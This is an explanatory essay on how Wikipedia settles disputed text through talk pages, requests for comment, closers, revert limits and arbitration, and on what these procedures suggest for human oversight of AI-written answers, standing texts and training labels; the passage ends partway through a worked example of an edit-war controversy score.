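# Wikipedia's talk pages, edit wars and arbitration as models for overseeing AI-generated text

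## How Wikipedia settles disputed text, and what overseeing AI text involves

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and almost anyone can edit. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger launched its English edition in January 2001, and the Wikimedia Foundation, an American nonprofit, hosts it. In November 2026 the English edition had about 7.27 million articles, and more than 30,000 people edit it more than five times a month. Nobody owns an article. The people who edit the pages on abortion or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict may agree on very little, but they have to end up with one text, because Wikipedia allows only one article on each subject and an editor who loses an argument may not start a rival article to get around it.

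Over 25 years, Wikipedia's editors have built a set of procedures for settling disputed text. These procedures have recently become relevant to AI language models, which now write about the same subjects for very large numbers of readers. Somebody has to check what the models write, and Wikipedia's editors have long experience of checking text on subjects they disagree about.

### A disputed sentence, from first edit to arbitration

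Wikipedia's no original research policy includes two example sentences that present the same facts. In the first, the United Nations has the stated aim of keeping international peace, *but* there have been 160 wars since its creation, which makes the UN look like a failure. In the second, the UN has the same aim, *and* there have been *only* 160 wars, which makes it look like a success.

Suppose that an editor, Anna, adds the "but" version to the article on the United Nations. On most pages, a change goes live as soon as the editor saves it. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, her edit is presumed to have consensus until somebody disputes or reverts it, and most agreement on Wikipedia is silent in this way. Her version is also stored in the article's revision history, a public list of saved versions that shows who made each change and when, usually with a short explanation called an edit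 summary. Any reader can compare two versions, and anyone who can edit the page can restore an old one, which makes it much less risky to let strangers publish changes without prior approval. Administrators can hide particular revisions, for example to protect somebody's personal information, but the rest of the history stays public.

A second editor, Ben, thinks the sentence is a smear and removes it. This is a revert, an edit that undoes another editor's change in whole or in part. Ben should explain his reason, and Anna should look for a compromise wording that addresses it before she tries again. If Ben reverts the compromise too, they should discuss it on the talk page, the article's public discussion page. If they skip the discussion and keep overriding each other, Wikipedia's edit warring page defines this as an edit war. They then risk a block, most predictably if either makes more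 than three reverts on the page within 24 hours.

On the talk page, Anna and Ben argue from sources and policies, and other editors who keep the article on their watchlists may join in. They are looking for consensus, which on Wikipedia is the outcome best supported by argument under the site's policies, whether or not a majority prefers it. Under Wikipedia's dispute resolution rules, editors must show that they have already discussed the dispute before they use almost any of the later steps. Exchanges in edit summaries do not count, and neither do conversations held away from Wikipedia, so a later reader can find the reasons for a decision in the same public place as the decision.

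If Anna and Ben get stuck, they can bring in people with no stake in the quarrel, and they have several ways to do it:

- A third opinion is non-binding advice from one outsider, for disputes between exactly two editors.
- Specialist noticeboards attract editors who know a particular policy well. One of them deals only with original research.
- At the dispute resolution noticeboard, a volunteer moderates the discussion and suggests compromises.
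- A request for comment, or RfC, is a formal and neutrally worded invitation to the wider community. A bot notifies editors who have signed up to receive such requests, and an uninvolved editor, the closer, may read the finished discussion and write down its outcome.

Editors don't have to take part in dispute resolution, but they can't delay the result by staying away. The rules also forbid taking the same complaint to one board after another in search of a better answer.

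When even the wider discussion ends without agreement, the consensus policy provides defaults. The article usually returns to the version that stood before the disputed change, so Anna's sentence would stay out. But if the sentence made a contentious claim about a living person, it would often come out even if it had been there for years and Ben was the one proposing to remove it. The defaults favor existing text except where a mistake could hurt somebody, and they leave a definite text on the page even when nobody wins the dispute. Any editor may reopen the matter with a new argument, but reopening a recently settled question without one counts as disruption.

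Suppose the RfC goes Anna's way and Ben will not accept it. He keeps deleting the sentence, insults the people who restore it, and opens a second account so that he appears to have an ally. An administrator can block him for any of this. If the dispute is too complicated for an administrator to resolve, another editor can ask the Arbitration Committee to hear the case. The committee is an elected panel whose decisions are binding and which can ban people from the site. It would examine Ben's conduct but would not decide whether the sentence about the 160 wars belongs in the article.

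### Content disputes and conduct disputes

That last point reflects the distinction Wikipedia makes throughout its system between disputes about content and disputes about conduct. According to the dispute resolution page, a dispute is about conduct if there would be no real disagreement once the editor stopped being disruptive. It is about content if the main trouble is that two editors cannot agree on what the article should contain. Anna and Ben began with a content dispute and later had a conduct dispute as well, which is common enough that editors have rules for keeping the two apart. They should discuss the text on the article's talk page and raise complaints about behavior elsewhere, first with the person concerned and then at a noticeboard. The administrators' noticeboards are not for arguments about content.

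Administrators are volunteer editors, not employees of the Wikimedia Foundation, who have extra technical powers. They can block accounts, lock pages against editing, and delete pages. The English edition had about 815 of them in November 2026. Under the standard procedure described on Wikipedia's administrators page in 2024, candidates take seven days of public questions and comments from other editors, and most who receive more than 75% support get the job. Administrators may decide whether an edit breaks a policy, but they have no authority to choose between two acceptable versions of a paragraph. They must not use their powers to gain an advantage in their own disputes, which the community takes to include old quarrels and subjects they have fought over before. Other editors can question any action they take, and the Arbitration Committee can remove their powers.

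The committee is similarly limited. It can override consensus on matters within its remit, but it does not settle content disputes or change policy. The Wikimedia Foundation is the site's legal owner, and its decisions take precedence over anything the editors agree. In ordinary disputes, though, no person or body on Wikipedia can rule that one side's account of the United Nations is right.

The line between judging behavior and judging text is less clear in practice than on paper. When an administrator blocks Ben for his behavior, the block also removes the sentence's main opponent from the talk page. Deciding who may argue therefore gives some power over the text, and a group with enough of that power could control the text without any authority to rule on it directly.

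### The three content policies

If no official decides what an article should contain, editors need shared grounds for arguing about it. Three policies provide most of these grounds, and each leads to a different result for Anna's sentence.

Verifiability requires that readers can trace an article's claims to reliable published sources. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, whoever adds or restores material must cite a source that directly supports it if anyone has challenged it or is likely to. An editor who knows something is true still has to wait until a reliable source has published it. In an older version of the policy, the wording of this principle was "verifiability, not truth". Anna can probably meet this requirement, since the UN's stated purpose is on record and she can cite a reference work for the number of wars. But people who want to include disputed material must also win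 consensus for it, even when it is well sourced.

Anna's problem is the ban on original research, which covers facts and ideas that no reliable source has published, as well as new conclusions that an editor reaches by combining published facts. If one source supports A and another supports B, an editor may write "A and B, therefore C" only when a reliable source has already made that argument about the article's subject. Anna's "but" implies that the UN has failed, and her sources may not contain that judgment. Ben's objection is sound, although it would apply equally to him if he added the "only" version. Anna can meet the requirement by finding a historian who has made the argument in print. The policy allows simple arithmetic, and it does not apply to talk pages, where editors can reason freely about sources.

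The neutral point of view policy applies once she finds her historian. Articles should represent the significant views published in reliable sources fairly and without taking a side. Editors state uncontested facts plainly and attribute opinions to the people who hold them. So the article would report that this historian considers the UN's record a failure. If other historians disagree, it would report that too, giving each view space according to its prominence in reliable sources. A view's popularity among editors or the public doesn't affect how much space it gets. Editors cannot set this policy aside by consensus.

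Anna and Ben will never settle whether the United Nations has failed. Under the three policies, they instead ask what reliable sources have published about its record, and in what proportion. That is a real question with better and worse answers, and they might settle it by going to the library. Editors now have some of their fights over which sources are reliable and how much space a minority view deserves.

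The standard of neutrality is itself in dispute. Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who now criticizes the site, contrasts the present policy with his last draft of it, from January 2002. His draft required editors to represent all sides of a dispute fairly and never "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". The present version requires them to represent views fairly and in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. The two versions give different results when a large part of the public holds a view that few reliable sources support. Sanger's wording gives that public more protection. The present wording keeps an article from presenting a fringe theory as the equal of established scholarship, but it gives a great deal of influence to whoever decides which sources are reliable.

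### Three things to oversee in an AI system

"Overseeing AI text" can mean at least three jobs, and a procedure that suits one may be useless for another.

One way to oversee AI text is to check a single answer. A user asks a chatbot whether the United Nations has kept the peace, and the model writes a paragraph for that user alone. No other reader sees it, so no other reader can object. The next person to ask may get a different paragraph. Even if the company keeps a log, the public has no revision history to consult and no talk page to complain on, and there are far too many answers for people to discuss one by one.

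Another job is to check standing text, meaning text that stays in place and that many people read. Examples include Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that one model writes and reviews, and machine-written passages that people paste into Wikipedia. This job is the closest to what Wikipedia's editors already do, because the text stays in place long enough for somebody to dispute it.

The remaining job is to oversee the rules and labels that shape a model before it is used. Developers write rules for the model's behavior and train it on labels, which are judgments on examples, such as a person's verdict on which of two answers is better. A rule against implying conclusions that no source has drawn could affect what the model writes about the United Nations and thousands of other subjects. People who work at this level can take their time over a small number of decisions. But a mistake here affects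 much more text than a bad sentence in one article does, and it may be hard to trace.

All of this is harder on contested topics, where informed people or large groups disagree about facts, framing or values. An overseer can run a program that a model has written, or check a sum against the correct result, but there is no correct account of the UN's record to check a model's text against. A fact-checker could pass both of the specimen sentences, because the difference between them lies entirely in the words "but" and "only".

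The difficulty differs by job. A user who receives a slanted answer can't easily notice the slant, because the missing view is not on the screen. Readers of a standing text can object, but their objections will conflict, and somebody has to decide which ones justify a change. When people label answers, two careful labelers can disagree about which of two answers is fairer, and a developer who follows the majority may learn more about the labelers than about the answers. In all these cases, overseers have to rely at least partly on judging the procedure, by asking who had the chance to object, what counted as a good reason, and whether outsiders can inspect the record.

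Wikipedia's editors, like people overseeing AI text, have never had an answer key, which is the main reason to look at their methods. The practical question is which methods could apply to single answers, which to standing texts, and which to rules and labels. Some look easy to transfer at first sight. For example, a company could already publish a revision history for a standing text and hold something like a request for comment on a proposed rule.

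Some of these checks are lost when one system is the only author. Other people scrutinized Anna's sentence because Ben disliked it and had as much power over the page as she did. A reader who can only send suggestions to a model doesn't have that power. The rule that keeps administrators out of their own disputes also has no obvious counterpart when the same model writes the text and reviews the complaints. Blocking would work differently too, because Wikipedia can continue without Ben, but an encyclopedia with a single author has no one left to write it if that author is blocked.

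## Talk pages, requests for comment and the judging of consensus

A Wikipedia talk page works much like an old internet forum. Editors open a section, sign their comments, and indent each reply beneath the comment it answers. Nobody chairs the discussion. If Anna and Ben agree there on their sentence about the United Nations, one of them edits the article and nobody has to record the result. Otherwise, somebody from outside the discussion may have to read the comments and judge whether the editors reached a consensus.

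Wikipedia's consensus policy sets rules for what counts even in an informal discussion. Editors should keep to sources, policy and the focus of the article, and "I just don't like it" usually carries no weight. An undisputed edit has presumed consensus, but editors can't always treat silence as agreement when it comes from an opponent who has already argued the point. Without that exception, editors with more time to keep replying would win many arguments.

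### What calms a talk-page dispute and what inflames it

Because the discussions are public, researchers can study them in bulk. Christine De Kock and Andreas Vlachos (2021) examined 7,425 talk-page disputes and found less conflict where editors hedged their claims or used deferential wording, such as "by the way". Disputes in which editors cited Wikipedia's policies at each other tended to escalate. In a 2022 follow-up, De Kock and colleagues ranked rebuttals from insults up to direct refutation of the other side's point, and found that higher-ranked rebuttals were associated with more constructive outcomes. Editors immediately answered a personal attack with another about 26% of the time.

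In Khazraie's 2020 study of disputes on 120 talk pages, the most common kind of rudeness was scorn or ridicule. About two-fifths of impolite comments got no reply. Of the replies that editors did make, 53.5% were offensive in turn and 37% were defensive, which included explaining oneself or asking what the critic was worried about.

Other researchers have found that editors who brought knowledge of the subject or worked on the wording tended to be more successful in these arguments than those who mainly debated policy. A discussion is also more likely to turn into a conflict when two editors go back and forth before a third person joins in. A program that used structural features of this kind could identify conflict-prone discussions with about 80% accuracy.

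These are correlations, and in some cases the causation could easily run the other way. For example, an editor who has lost patience may start citing policies because the dispute is already going badly. Other research has found that experienced editors reduce reverts when they cite policies such as neutral point of view, so these correlations don't show that people should stop mentioning the rules. The finding about back-and-forth threads is easier to act on, because it suggests bringing in a third person early. Requests for comment do this on a larger scale.

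### How a request for comment runs

Any editor can open a request for comment, or RfC, once ordinary discussion has failed. According to Amy Zhang's *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion* (2019), the editor starts a new section on the talk page, tags it as an RfC, and states the issue neutrally as a question or a proposal. For Anna's sentence, the editor could ask "Should the article describe the UN's record on peace as a failure?" but not "Should we let Ben go on whitewashing the UN?"

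According to Wikipedia's requests for comment (RfC) FAQ, a loaded question may be a good reason to fix the wording but not to halt or restart the RfC, because slanted questions rarely sway Wikipedia's editors. The rule is appealing because without it the losing side could always complain about the question, but bad questions may do more damage than the FAQ suggests.

Legobot, a bot, then advertises the RfC by listing it on pages sorted by subject and sending invitations to editors picked at random from those who might be interested. About 2,360 editors were on its volunteer list in 2019, each with a monthly limit on invitations. Anyone can also post a notice by hand, for example at the village pump, a set of site-wide discussion pages. Both the wording and the choice of recipients must be neutral. An editor who invites only likely allies is canvassing, which the consensus policy treats as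 disruptive.

A request for comment (RfC) stays open for 30 days by default. Participants may end it early if the result is obvious, though they generally wait at least a week. After 30 days, Legobot removes the RfC tag even if the dispute is unresolved, but people who are still arguing can put it back. Some RfCs include a section where people briefly state their positions. Under the consensus policy, this is a structured discussion even though it looks like a poll, and positions explained through policy count the most.

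Some RfCs end informally, because nearly everybody agrees or the editor who opened the request withdraws it. In others, a closer writes a statement of the outcome, which stays with the discussion in a shaded box. In the rest, people stop commenting and nobody closes the discussion.

### How a closer weighs the arguments

A closer doesn't have to be an administrator. According to Wikipedia's essay *Advice on closing discussions*, which is not binding, the closer should be uninvolved and experienced, and ideally shouldn't care how the discussion comes out. Wanting to close a particular RfC is a reason not to close it. Even the appearance of involvement can be a problem, since it gives the losing side a reason to challenge the result.

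The closer's job is to describe what the participants decided. Editors have a word, "supervote", for a closing statement in which the closer decides the question personally. But describing the decision takes a good deal of judgment, because the closer has to give some comments more weight than others:

- Arguments that rest on a policy count for more than arguments that rest on a guideline, and arguments from a policy's central idea count for more than arguments from a minor clause. A closer should disregard an argument that misreads the policy or doesn't address the question.
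- A comment that says only "per the previous editor" comes into play after the substantial ones. Writing "strong support" tells the closer how much somebody cares and adds no weight, or else everybody would write it.
- If one side has answered the other's points and had no answer in return, that may matter. Silence can also mean that people have grown tired of replying to somebody who answers every comment.
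- Second accounts, people who came because of canvassing, and accounts that edit on nothing else normally get little or no weight.

The number of people on each side matters mostly when a policy needs interpreting, because it shows which reading the community finds more convincing. An invalid argument remains invalid no matter how many people repeat it. As a very rough guide, discussions that end in "no consensus" usually have between 30% and 70% support.

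In an invented example, an RfC asks whether an article about a dam should say that the dam caused a flood in 1974. Nine editors say yes and four say no. Of the nine, three say that everyone in the valley knows it, two write only that they agree with the comment above, one offers an analysis of old photographs, and one has a new account that has edited nothing else. The remaining two cite a newspaper column from the week of the flood. The four opponents cite a public inquiry and two later histories, which all conclude that the river had burst its banks before the water reached the dam. They add that the newspaper later corrected its column, and nobody answers their arguments.

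The closer can set aside the appeals to local knowledge, which have no source, and the photographs, which are original research. Comments that only agree with others add little, and the new account adds almost nothing. The remaining evidence is a corrected newspaper column in favor of the sentence and an inquiry and two histories against it, so the closer can find a consensus against the sentence even though 69% of the participants wanted it. A good closer might also record that both sides accept that many residents blamed the dam, and that the article could report this.

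If none of the four opponents had mentioned the inquiry but the closer knew about it, using that knowledge in the closing statement would be a supervote. The closer should instead join the discussion as a participant, tell the others about the inquiry, and leave the closing to somebody else.

Wikipedia's essay on closing discussions warns closers that they may give credence to nonsense unless they know which sources in a field are reputable. It also warns them to avoid any judgment of reliability that could itself be controversial. When a dispute is entirely about which sources to trust, closers may be unable to follow both pieces of advice.

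A closer also has to consider wider agreements made outside the discussion, which a few editors on one page can't overrule. If five people on the dam's talk page decide to accept anonymous blogs as sources, the closer should disregard their decision, because a much larger group settled the rule on sources. On subjects such as abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, dozens of editors have already taken part in decisions, and changing one generally takes a discussion at least as large. This protects settled compromises from small groups, but it also makes old decisions, including bad ones, hard to revisit.

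### Challenging a closure

An editor who thinks a closer misjudged a discussion normally asks the closer about it first, and the closer may clarify, amend or withdraw the closing statement. A closer has good reason to do so after learning, for example, that one person took part under several accounts. In September 2025, an editor who had just closed a proposal to rename the article on that year's revolution in Nepal found the objections valid and asked for a second look on Wikipedia's "Discussions for discussion" page.

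If the closer won't change the decision, the objector can ask the community to review it. Disputes about article titles and deletions have their own review boards, and challenges to RfC closures usually go to the administrators' noticeboard. Reviewers consider whether the closer read the discussion reasonably. They aren't supposed to reargue the original question, so a challenge shouldn't succeed merely because an editor thinks the wrong side won. Reviewers usually uphold a reasonable reading even if another closer might have read the discussion differently.

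Closers can guard against being overturned by explaining why they gave certain comments less weight, especially if the result goes against the majority, and by acknowledging the losing side's arguments. A long explanation gives objectors more to dispute, but it also makes real mistakes easier to find and correct. For very contentious questions, a panel of administrators, typically three, can close the discussion together. Closers normally leave the resulting edit to others, because choosing the exact words would draw them into the dispute.

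### How many disputes get an answer

All this depends on somebody volunteering to be the closer, and often nobody does. In *Deliberation and Resolution on Wikipedia* (2018), Jane Im, Amy Zhang, Christopher Schilling and David Karger studied 7,316 RfCs that editors opened on the English Wikipedia from 2011 to 2017. They read a random sample of 40 in detail and interviewed ten of the most frequent closers. Im (2018) released the RfC dataset as *rfc.sql*.

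Closers had written a formal statement for 57.65% of the RfCs. A lack of formal closure isn't necessarily a failure, since some discussions end in obvious agreement. But 78% of the unclosed RfCs showed no sign that the participants had ended them informally either. About a third of all the RfCs had therefore gone stale, with no stated outcome even after discussions that were sometimes long.

The researchers identified several causes from the interviews and their own reading. Inexperienced editors opened RfCs with vague or slanted questions. Experienced outsiders took no interest in obscure subjects. Bickering in other discussions discouraged newcomers from joining and made the threads harder to close. Vice, in *A Third of Wikipedia Discussions Are Stuck in Forever Beefs*, added that the participants had often quarreled before, over earlier edits. The finding about questions seems to conflict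 with the advice in the FAQ. Perhaps a slanted question really doesn't change many participants' minds, but it can still leave a closer with 40 comments that answer slightly different questions.

The team also trained a model to predict which RfCs would go stale. It was right 75.3% of the time, a modest improvement of about eight percentage points over always guessing that an RfC would not go stale. It came close to that accuracy within a week of an RfC's opening. The most useful predictors were the size and shape of the discussion and the interest and experience of the participants. A warning after one week would leave three more weeks to invite people or fix the question.

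The shortage of closers may matter more than any fault in the discussions. Zhang told MIT News, in *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, that too few people want to close RfCs, especially the long and consequential ones. The problem outlasted the study period. In May 2024, Wikipedia's closure requests page, where editors ask for a closer, still listed an RfC about DC Comics that had opened 153 days earlier.

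The record of the dispute resolution noticeboard, where a volunteer moderates between the parties, looks much worse. De Kock and Vlachos counted 2,520 cases up to mid-2020, of which 237 ended in success and 149 in failure. Volunteers closed the other 2,134, about 85%, without a result. Many of those never reached mediation, because volunteers turn away disputes whose parties haven't tried other steps first. Of the 386 cases that ended in success or failure, 61% were successes. So the noticeboard seems fairly good at helping with the few disputes it handles to the end, but of little use to most people who bring one. The Mediation Committee, an older and more formal body, shut down in 2018 because it had so little to do.

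### Votes, first comments and veterans in deletion debates

The largest body of evidence on how editors judge consensus comes from a separate forum, Articles for deletion, where editors decide whether a subject should have an article. Participants usually begin with a bolded word such as "keep" or "delete" and then give a reason. The debate lasts at least a week, and an administrator normally closes it. If there is no consensus, the article stays. *Analyzing Wikipedia Deletion Debates with a Group Decision-Making Forecast Model* (Mayfield and Black, 2019) gathered about 400,000 of these debates from 2005 to 2018 and analyzed 369,592 of them.

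Their results cast some doubt on the principle that consensus isn't a vote. Excluding ties, administrators followed the majority in 94.8% of debates. When deletion led by two or more votes, they almost never overruled the majority. A program given only the vote tallies predicted the outcomes about as accurately as one also given the text of the arguments.

Administrators may simply be counting votes and calling the result consensus. But the tally may already reflect the arguments, because people who arrive at a debate can read them before voting. If somebody shows early on that no reliable source has ever covered a subject, most later participants will vote to delete. We can't tell from these figures how much each explanation contributes. The figures also come from small debates, which averaged 4.3 votes in the last ten years of the data, and many of them must have been easy to decide. The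 same figure may not apply to RfCs, which often ask more open questions and run for a month.

The first vote in a deletion debate strongly predicts the result. When it was for deletion, the article was deleted 84.5% of the time, against a baseline of 63.9%. When it was to keep the article, the article survived 62.2% of the time, against a baseline of 20.7%. Earlier researchers had called this pattern herding. Mayfield and Black say they haven't shown a causal effect, since an obviously worthwhile article will attract an early vote to keep it and will probably survive anyway. Still, the gap for "keep" is very large, and anyone designing a similar procedure could easily guard against herding by collecting participants' initial opinions before showing them anyone else's.

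Experienced editors do most of the talking. Of the 161,266 participants, 1,218 (less than 1%) made half of all the contributions. More than three-quarters contributed fewer than five times, and the most common pattern was to join one debate and never return. In earlier work, Geiger and Ford found that 74% of debates from 2007 to 2011 had no newcomers, and that the people who had written an article joined the debate about it less than a fifth of the time.

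Some concentration of activity is to be expected in any volunteer organization, and the most active participants were no more likely than others to end up on the winning side. Lam and colleagues judged the quality of decisions by whether editors later reversed them, for example by re-creating a deleted article, and found that larger groups with a mix of experienced and newer editors made the best decisions. The greater concern is who is missing from these debates. Schneider and colleagues read 72 debates closely and found that novices used policy ineffectively while experts relied too much on stock phrases. A newcomer with a good point could lose such a debate without learning how to argue it.

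More recent work uses finer categories. In *Wikipedia is Not a Dictionary, Delete!*, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2025) trained language models to sort 18,528 English debates from 2021 to 2024 into eight possible outcomes. Deletions were easier to predict than other results, and debates that had ended in "no consensus" were very hard. For those debates, the model they examined most closely split its guesses almost evenly between "no consensus", "delete" and "keep". These were small models of a kind that dates from 2018 to 2020, so a current one might do better. But the difficulty could also come from inconsistent closures, if administrators differ on how divided a debate must be to count as "no consensus".

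### Larry Sanger's objection to "consensus"

Sanger thinks that calling the procedure "consensus" is dishonest. In *End decision-making by "consensus"*, one of nine theses on reforming Wikipedia, he describes consensus as an "institutional fiction" that hides legitimate dissent. He says that editors in the early days never expected to agree about the facts of a controversy. They hoped to agree on a text that laid out the competing views side by side, and this text was the consensus. Today, he argues, one side wins a bureaucratic contest, usually because it has more senior editors and administrators, and then announces that the community has spoken.

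Sanger wants Wikipedia to stop using the word "consensus" and suggests a few ways to decide disputes. A randomly chosen part of a committee could vote on them, with a check that each member is a single identifiable person. Votes could count for more when people who usually disagree support the same answer, as in Community Notes on X. The parties could also be required to spend at least 24 hours trying to agree on exactly what they disagree about. In another of his nine theses, he proposes that Wikipedia allow competing articles on the same subject, each written from a declared point of view.

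One reader replied to Sanger that an ordinary dictionary definition of consensus includes general agreement and even the will of the majority, so the name fits well enough. Sanger answered that a group can only reach a consensus if it can also fail to reach one. Wikipedia's procedure meets that condition, because "no consensus" is a standard result, but it fails Sanger's stricter test, under which any significant disagreement means there is no consensus. In the dam example, four editors prevailed over nine, and few people outside Wikipedia would call that a consensus.

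Wikipedia records dissent on talk pages, which readers of its articles rarely see. Anyone can read the losing arguments there, and a careful closer will have described them. But the article itself doesn't show that editors fought over a sentence or how narrowly they decided it, and most readers have no reason to look further.

Sanger's 24-hour rule would take little effort and is aimed at badly framed questions, a problem that Im and colleagues documented. His random panel would deal with another weakness, that consensus forms among whoever turns up. The Chinese-language Wikipedia is an extreme case. Mainland China blocks it, and editors who write in the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong outnumber those who write in simplified characters, although about 45 times as many people use simplified characters. A panel drawn from the existing editors would still have that imbalance.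 A plain vote would also have put the false statement about the dam into the article, unless the panel had read the inquiry.

Competing articles are riskier. A minority that keeps losing on the talk page could publish its case in full, and readers could compare the versions. But if Anna and Ben each had an article, neither would need the other's agreement, and they would have little reason to answer each other. Feng Shi and colleagues have found that politically mixed groups of editors tend to write better articles than one-sided groups, and that is a large benefit to lose. Editors would probably also keep fighting, since somebody would have to decide which points of view deserve an article and which article readers see first.

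### A fixed question, a public record and a signed decision

An RfC can work even when editors are bad-tempered, but it works less well when the question changes. If somebody rewrites the question halfway through, the closer has to compare timestamps to work out which version each person was answering. If there are several proposals, people may agree that the present text is bad but disagree about what should replace it, and the closer may be able to report only that the text is bad. Editors can avoid some of this by asking separately whether the text should change and how. People who wanted to use a public discussion to decide how to label a model's answers would need to take the same care, because a label is only useful if everyone was answering the same question.

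The record has to be public because reviewers of a challenged closure can't check the closer's reading of comments they can't see. In one experiment, showing people the discussion behind an article generally lowered their opinion of that article's quality, especially if the discussion revealed conflict, but the same people reported a better opinion of Wikipedia as a whole. An organization that worries about how each of its texts looks would be tempted to keep the discussions private, and would then lose the trust that comes from showing them.

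The hardest person to find for judging consensus is someone with no stake in the result who will read the whole discussion. Zhang gave people ten minutes to get an overview of a long online discussion, and without summaries most of them ran out of time before they were halfway through. Zhang's remedy is Wikum, a tool that lets people summarize a thread piece by piece and lets readers open any summary to see the comments under it. Readers who had summaries recalled slightly more of the discussion, but the difference was not statistically significant. The people writing the summaries found it hard to represent opinions they disagreed with fairly, and closers face the same difficulty. Chatbots now make it very easy to add long comments to a discussion, which gives closers more to read.

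Software may well take over part of that reading, but an unsigned summary leaves the losing side with no one to question. A closer who signs the summary has to defend the reasoning in public and can withdraw it.

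## Reverts, edit wars and the rules that limit them

Ben could remove Anna's sentence about the United Nations in a few seconds, though she had probably spent much longer writing it. Restoring an old version takes only a click or two, so undoing a bad edit is usually less work than making it. This helps editors keep up with vandals. *Temporal Analysis of the Wikigraph* (Buriol, Castillo and colleagues, 2006) found that about 70% of reverts came within an hour.

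Editors can just as easily revert people who meant well. *Don't bite the newbies* (Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl) analyzed 400,000 revisions and found that reverts strongly discourage the editors whose work they undo, although Wikipedia still gains more good work from reverts than it loses. *How Did They Build the Free Encyclopedia?* (Ren, Zhang and Kraut, 2023), a review of 217 articles, adds that newcomers get reverted more often than others. Reverts demoralize newcomers most when they come from an experienced editor or without an explanation. Those who keep editing get reverted less later, either because their work has improved or because they have become more cautious.

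A revert also settles nothing by itself, because Anna can put her sentence back as easily as Ben took it out.

### The three-revert rule

Since November 2004, Wikipedia has limited how often one person can do this. An editor must not make more than three reverts on a single page within 24 hours, so the fourth revert breaks the rule. Wikipedia's edit warring page fills in the details:

- Partial reverts count as much as full ones, whichever tool the editor uses. The reverts don't have to involve the same material.
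- Several edits in a row count as one revert if nobody else edits in between.
- The limit applies to a person, not an account, so a second account doesn't bring three more reverts.
- A fourth revert just after the 24 hours are up will usually count as edit warring anyway.

Editors once disagreed about whether the three-revert rule counted only reverts of the same material. In early 2005 an administrator blocked Steve Rubenstein, a long-time editor, and his opponent in a fight over the article on race. According to *Three-revert rule enforcement practices debated* (2005), in Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, editors then argued at length about how literally to apply the rule. The rule now covers reverts of any material. This is stricter, but an administrator can apply it by counting reverts, without deciding whether two changes belong to the same dispute.

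Some reverts don't count toward the limit. Editors may undo their own edits and, within reason, other people's changes to their own user pages. They may also revert:

- edits by banned users, or by the extra accounts of banned or blocked users;
- obvious vandalism and unambiguous spam;
- clear copyright violations and content that is clearly illegal under American law;
- contentious claims about living people that are libelous, biased or poorly sourced.

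Editors also get some leeway when they protect the quality of a featured article while it is on Wikipedia's main page. Anyone who claims an exemption should explain it where others can see. Ben couldn't claim one for reverting Anna's sentence, because a slanted edit made in good faith isn't vandalism, and being right doesn't exempt an editor either.

No software enforces the rule. Somebody has to notice a violation and report it, and an administrator then decides whether to warn or block the editor. A first block commonly lasts 24 hours. Someone who breaks the rule by mistake may avoid a block by undoing their own last revert. Persistent edit warriors can expect longer blocks or a ban.

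Suppose that Anna and Ben ignore the talk page and revert each other all afternoon. Ben reaches the limit of three reverts first, because his first removal of Anna's sentence counted as a revert and her adding it didn't. Once Anna has also made three, her sentence is on the page and Ben can't remove it again until the next day. He has to persuade somebody else to do it, which is the point of the rule. If the sentence ought to go, another editor may well remove it without being asked.

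Because the three-revert limit applies to each person, three friends can make nine reverts a day without breaking it, while a lone opponent can make only three. That gives people a reason to recruit allies or open secret accounts. The limit also does little to stop edit wars among many people, such as one in 2008 over the biography of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, Turkey's first president, in which 20 editors made 105 reverts. Under the policy, nobody is entitled to three reverts, and administrators can block people for edit warring before their fourth. But deciding when to block someone early takes judgment, and a numerical limit is appealing because it requires very little.

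### One-revert limits and page protection

On subjects where three reverts a day is too many, administrators, the Arbitration Committee or the community can impose a one-revert rule on a page or a particular editor. It otherwise works like the three-revert rule, though it sometimes covers a week or a month instead of a day, or requires editors to explain each revert on the talk page. A zero-revert rule forbids an editor to revert at all, apart from the usual exemptions.

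Administrators can also protect a page, which locks it against some or all editors for a time. Under full protection, only administrators can edit. This stops an edit war without anyone having to work out who started it, but it freezes whichever version is in place and shuts out people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

Milder protection stops only new or unregistered users from editing. In July 2022, editors were fighting over how the article on recessions should define the word, and right-wing commentators set off more edit warring by accusing them of adopting the Biden administration's interpretation. After an administrator barred new users from editing the page, the remaining editors agreed to explain that definitions vary.

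### What the rule changed

Buriol and colleagues found that when the three-revert rule came in, double reverts, in which an editor answers one revert with another, fell almost immediately from 7.8% of all reverts to less than 4%. The share stayed below 5% until their data ended in early 2006. People sometimes credit the rule with cutting reverts by half, apparently because of this finding, but total reverts kept rising as a share of edits, to nearly 6% by the end of the study and about 10% by 2010.

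The rule seems to have roughly halved the rate at which editors retaliated, though it did not halve reverts. That is a good result for one sentence of policy, and it suggests that many editors changed their behavior well before the fourth revert. A gradual cause, such as vandalism making up a growing share of the total, is also less likely because the drop was sudden.

Buriol and colleagues found reverts by searching edit summaries for "revert" or "rv". Wikipedia's one-click tool added such a note automatically, but people who reverted by hand could leave it out, and the new rule gave them a reason to. Some of the drop could therefore come from reverts that editors stopped labeling. The researchers also had no comparison group, since the rule applied to everyone at once.

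### A measure of controversy

To find edit wars without relying on what editors write about their edits, Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, compared the versions themselves. If version 12 of an article is identical to version 10, then whoever saved version 12 reverted whoever saved version 11. The researchers ignored reverts of one's own edits and kept only mutual reverts, which means pairs of editors who had each reverted the other at least once. They then gave each article a controversy score, *M*:

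*M* = *E* × Σ min(*N*ᵈ, *N*ʳ)

For each pair, *N*ᵈ is the number of edits the reverted editor has made to the article, and *N*ʳ is the number the reverting editor has made. "Min" is the smaller of the two, and Σ is the sum of these smaller numbers for all pairs except the one with the highest value. *E* is the number of editors who have taken part in mutual reverts on the article.

Taking the smaller number keeps vandalism from dominating the score. Vandals rarely make many edits before getting blocked, so a pair that includes a vandal adds very little, but two people who have each edited the page hundreds of times add a lot. Multiplying by *E* raises the score when more people take part in the edit war.

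Suppose that Anna has made 40 edits to the article on the United Nations, Ben 25, Carla 10 and Dev 3. Counting each pair once, the mutual reverts look like this:

| Pair | Edits to the article | Smaller number |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 40 and 25 | 25 (left out) |
| Anna and Carla | 40 and 10 | 10 |
| Ben and Dev | 25 and 3 | 3 |

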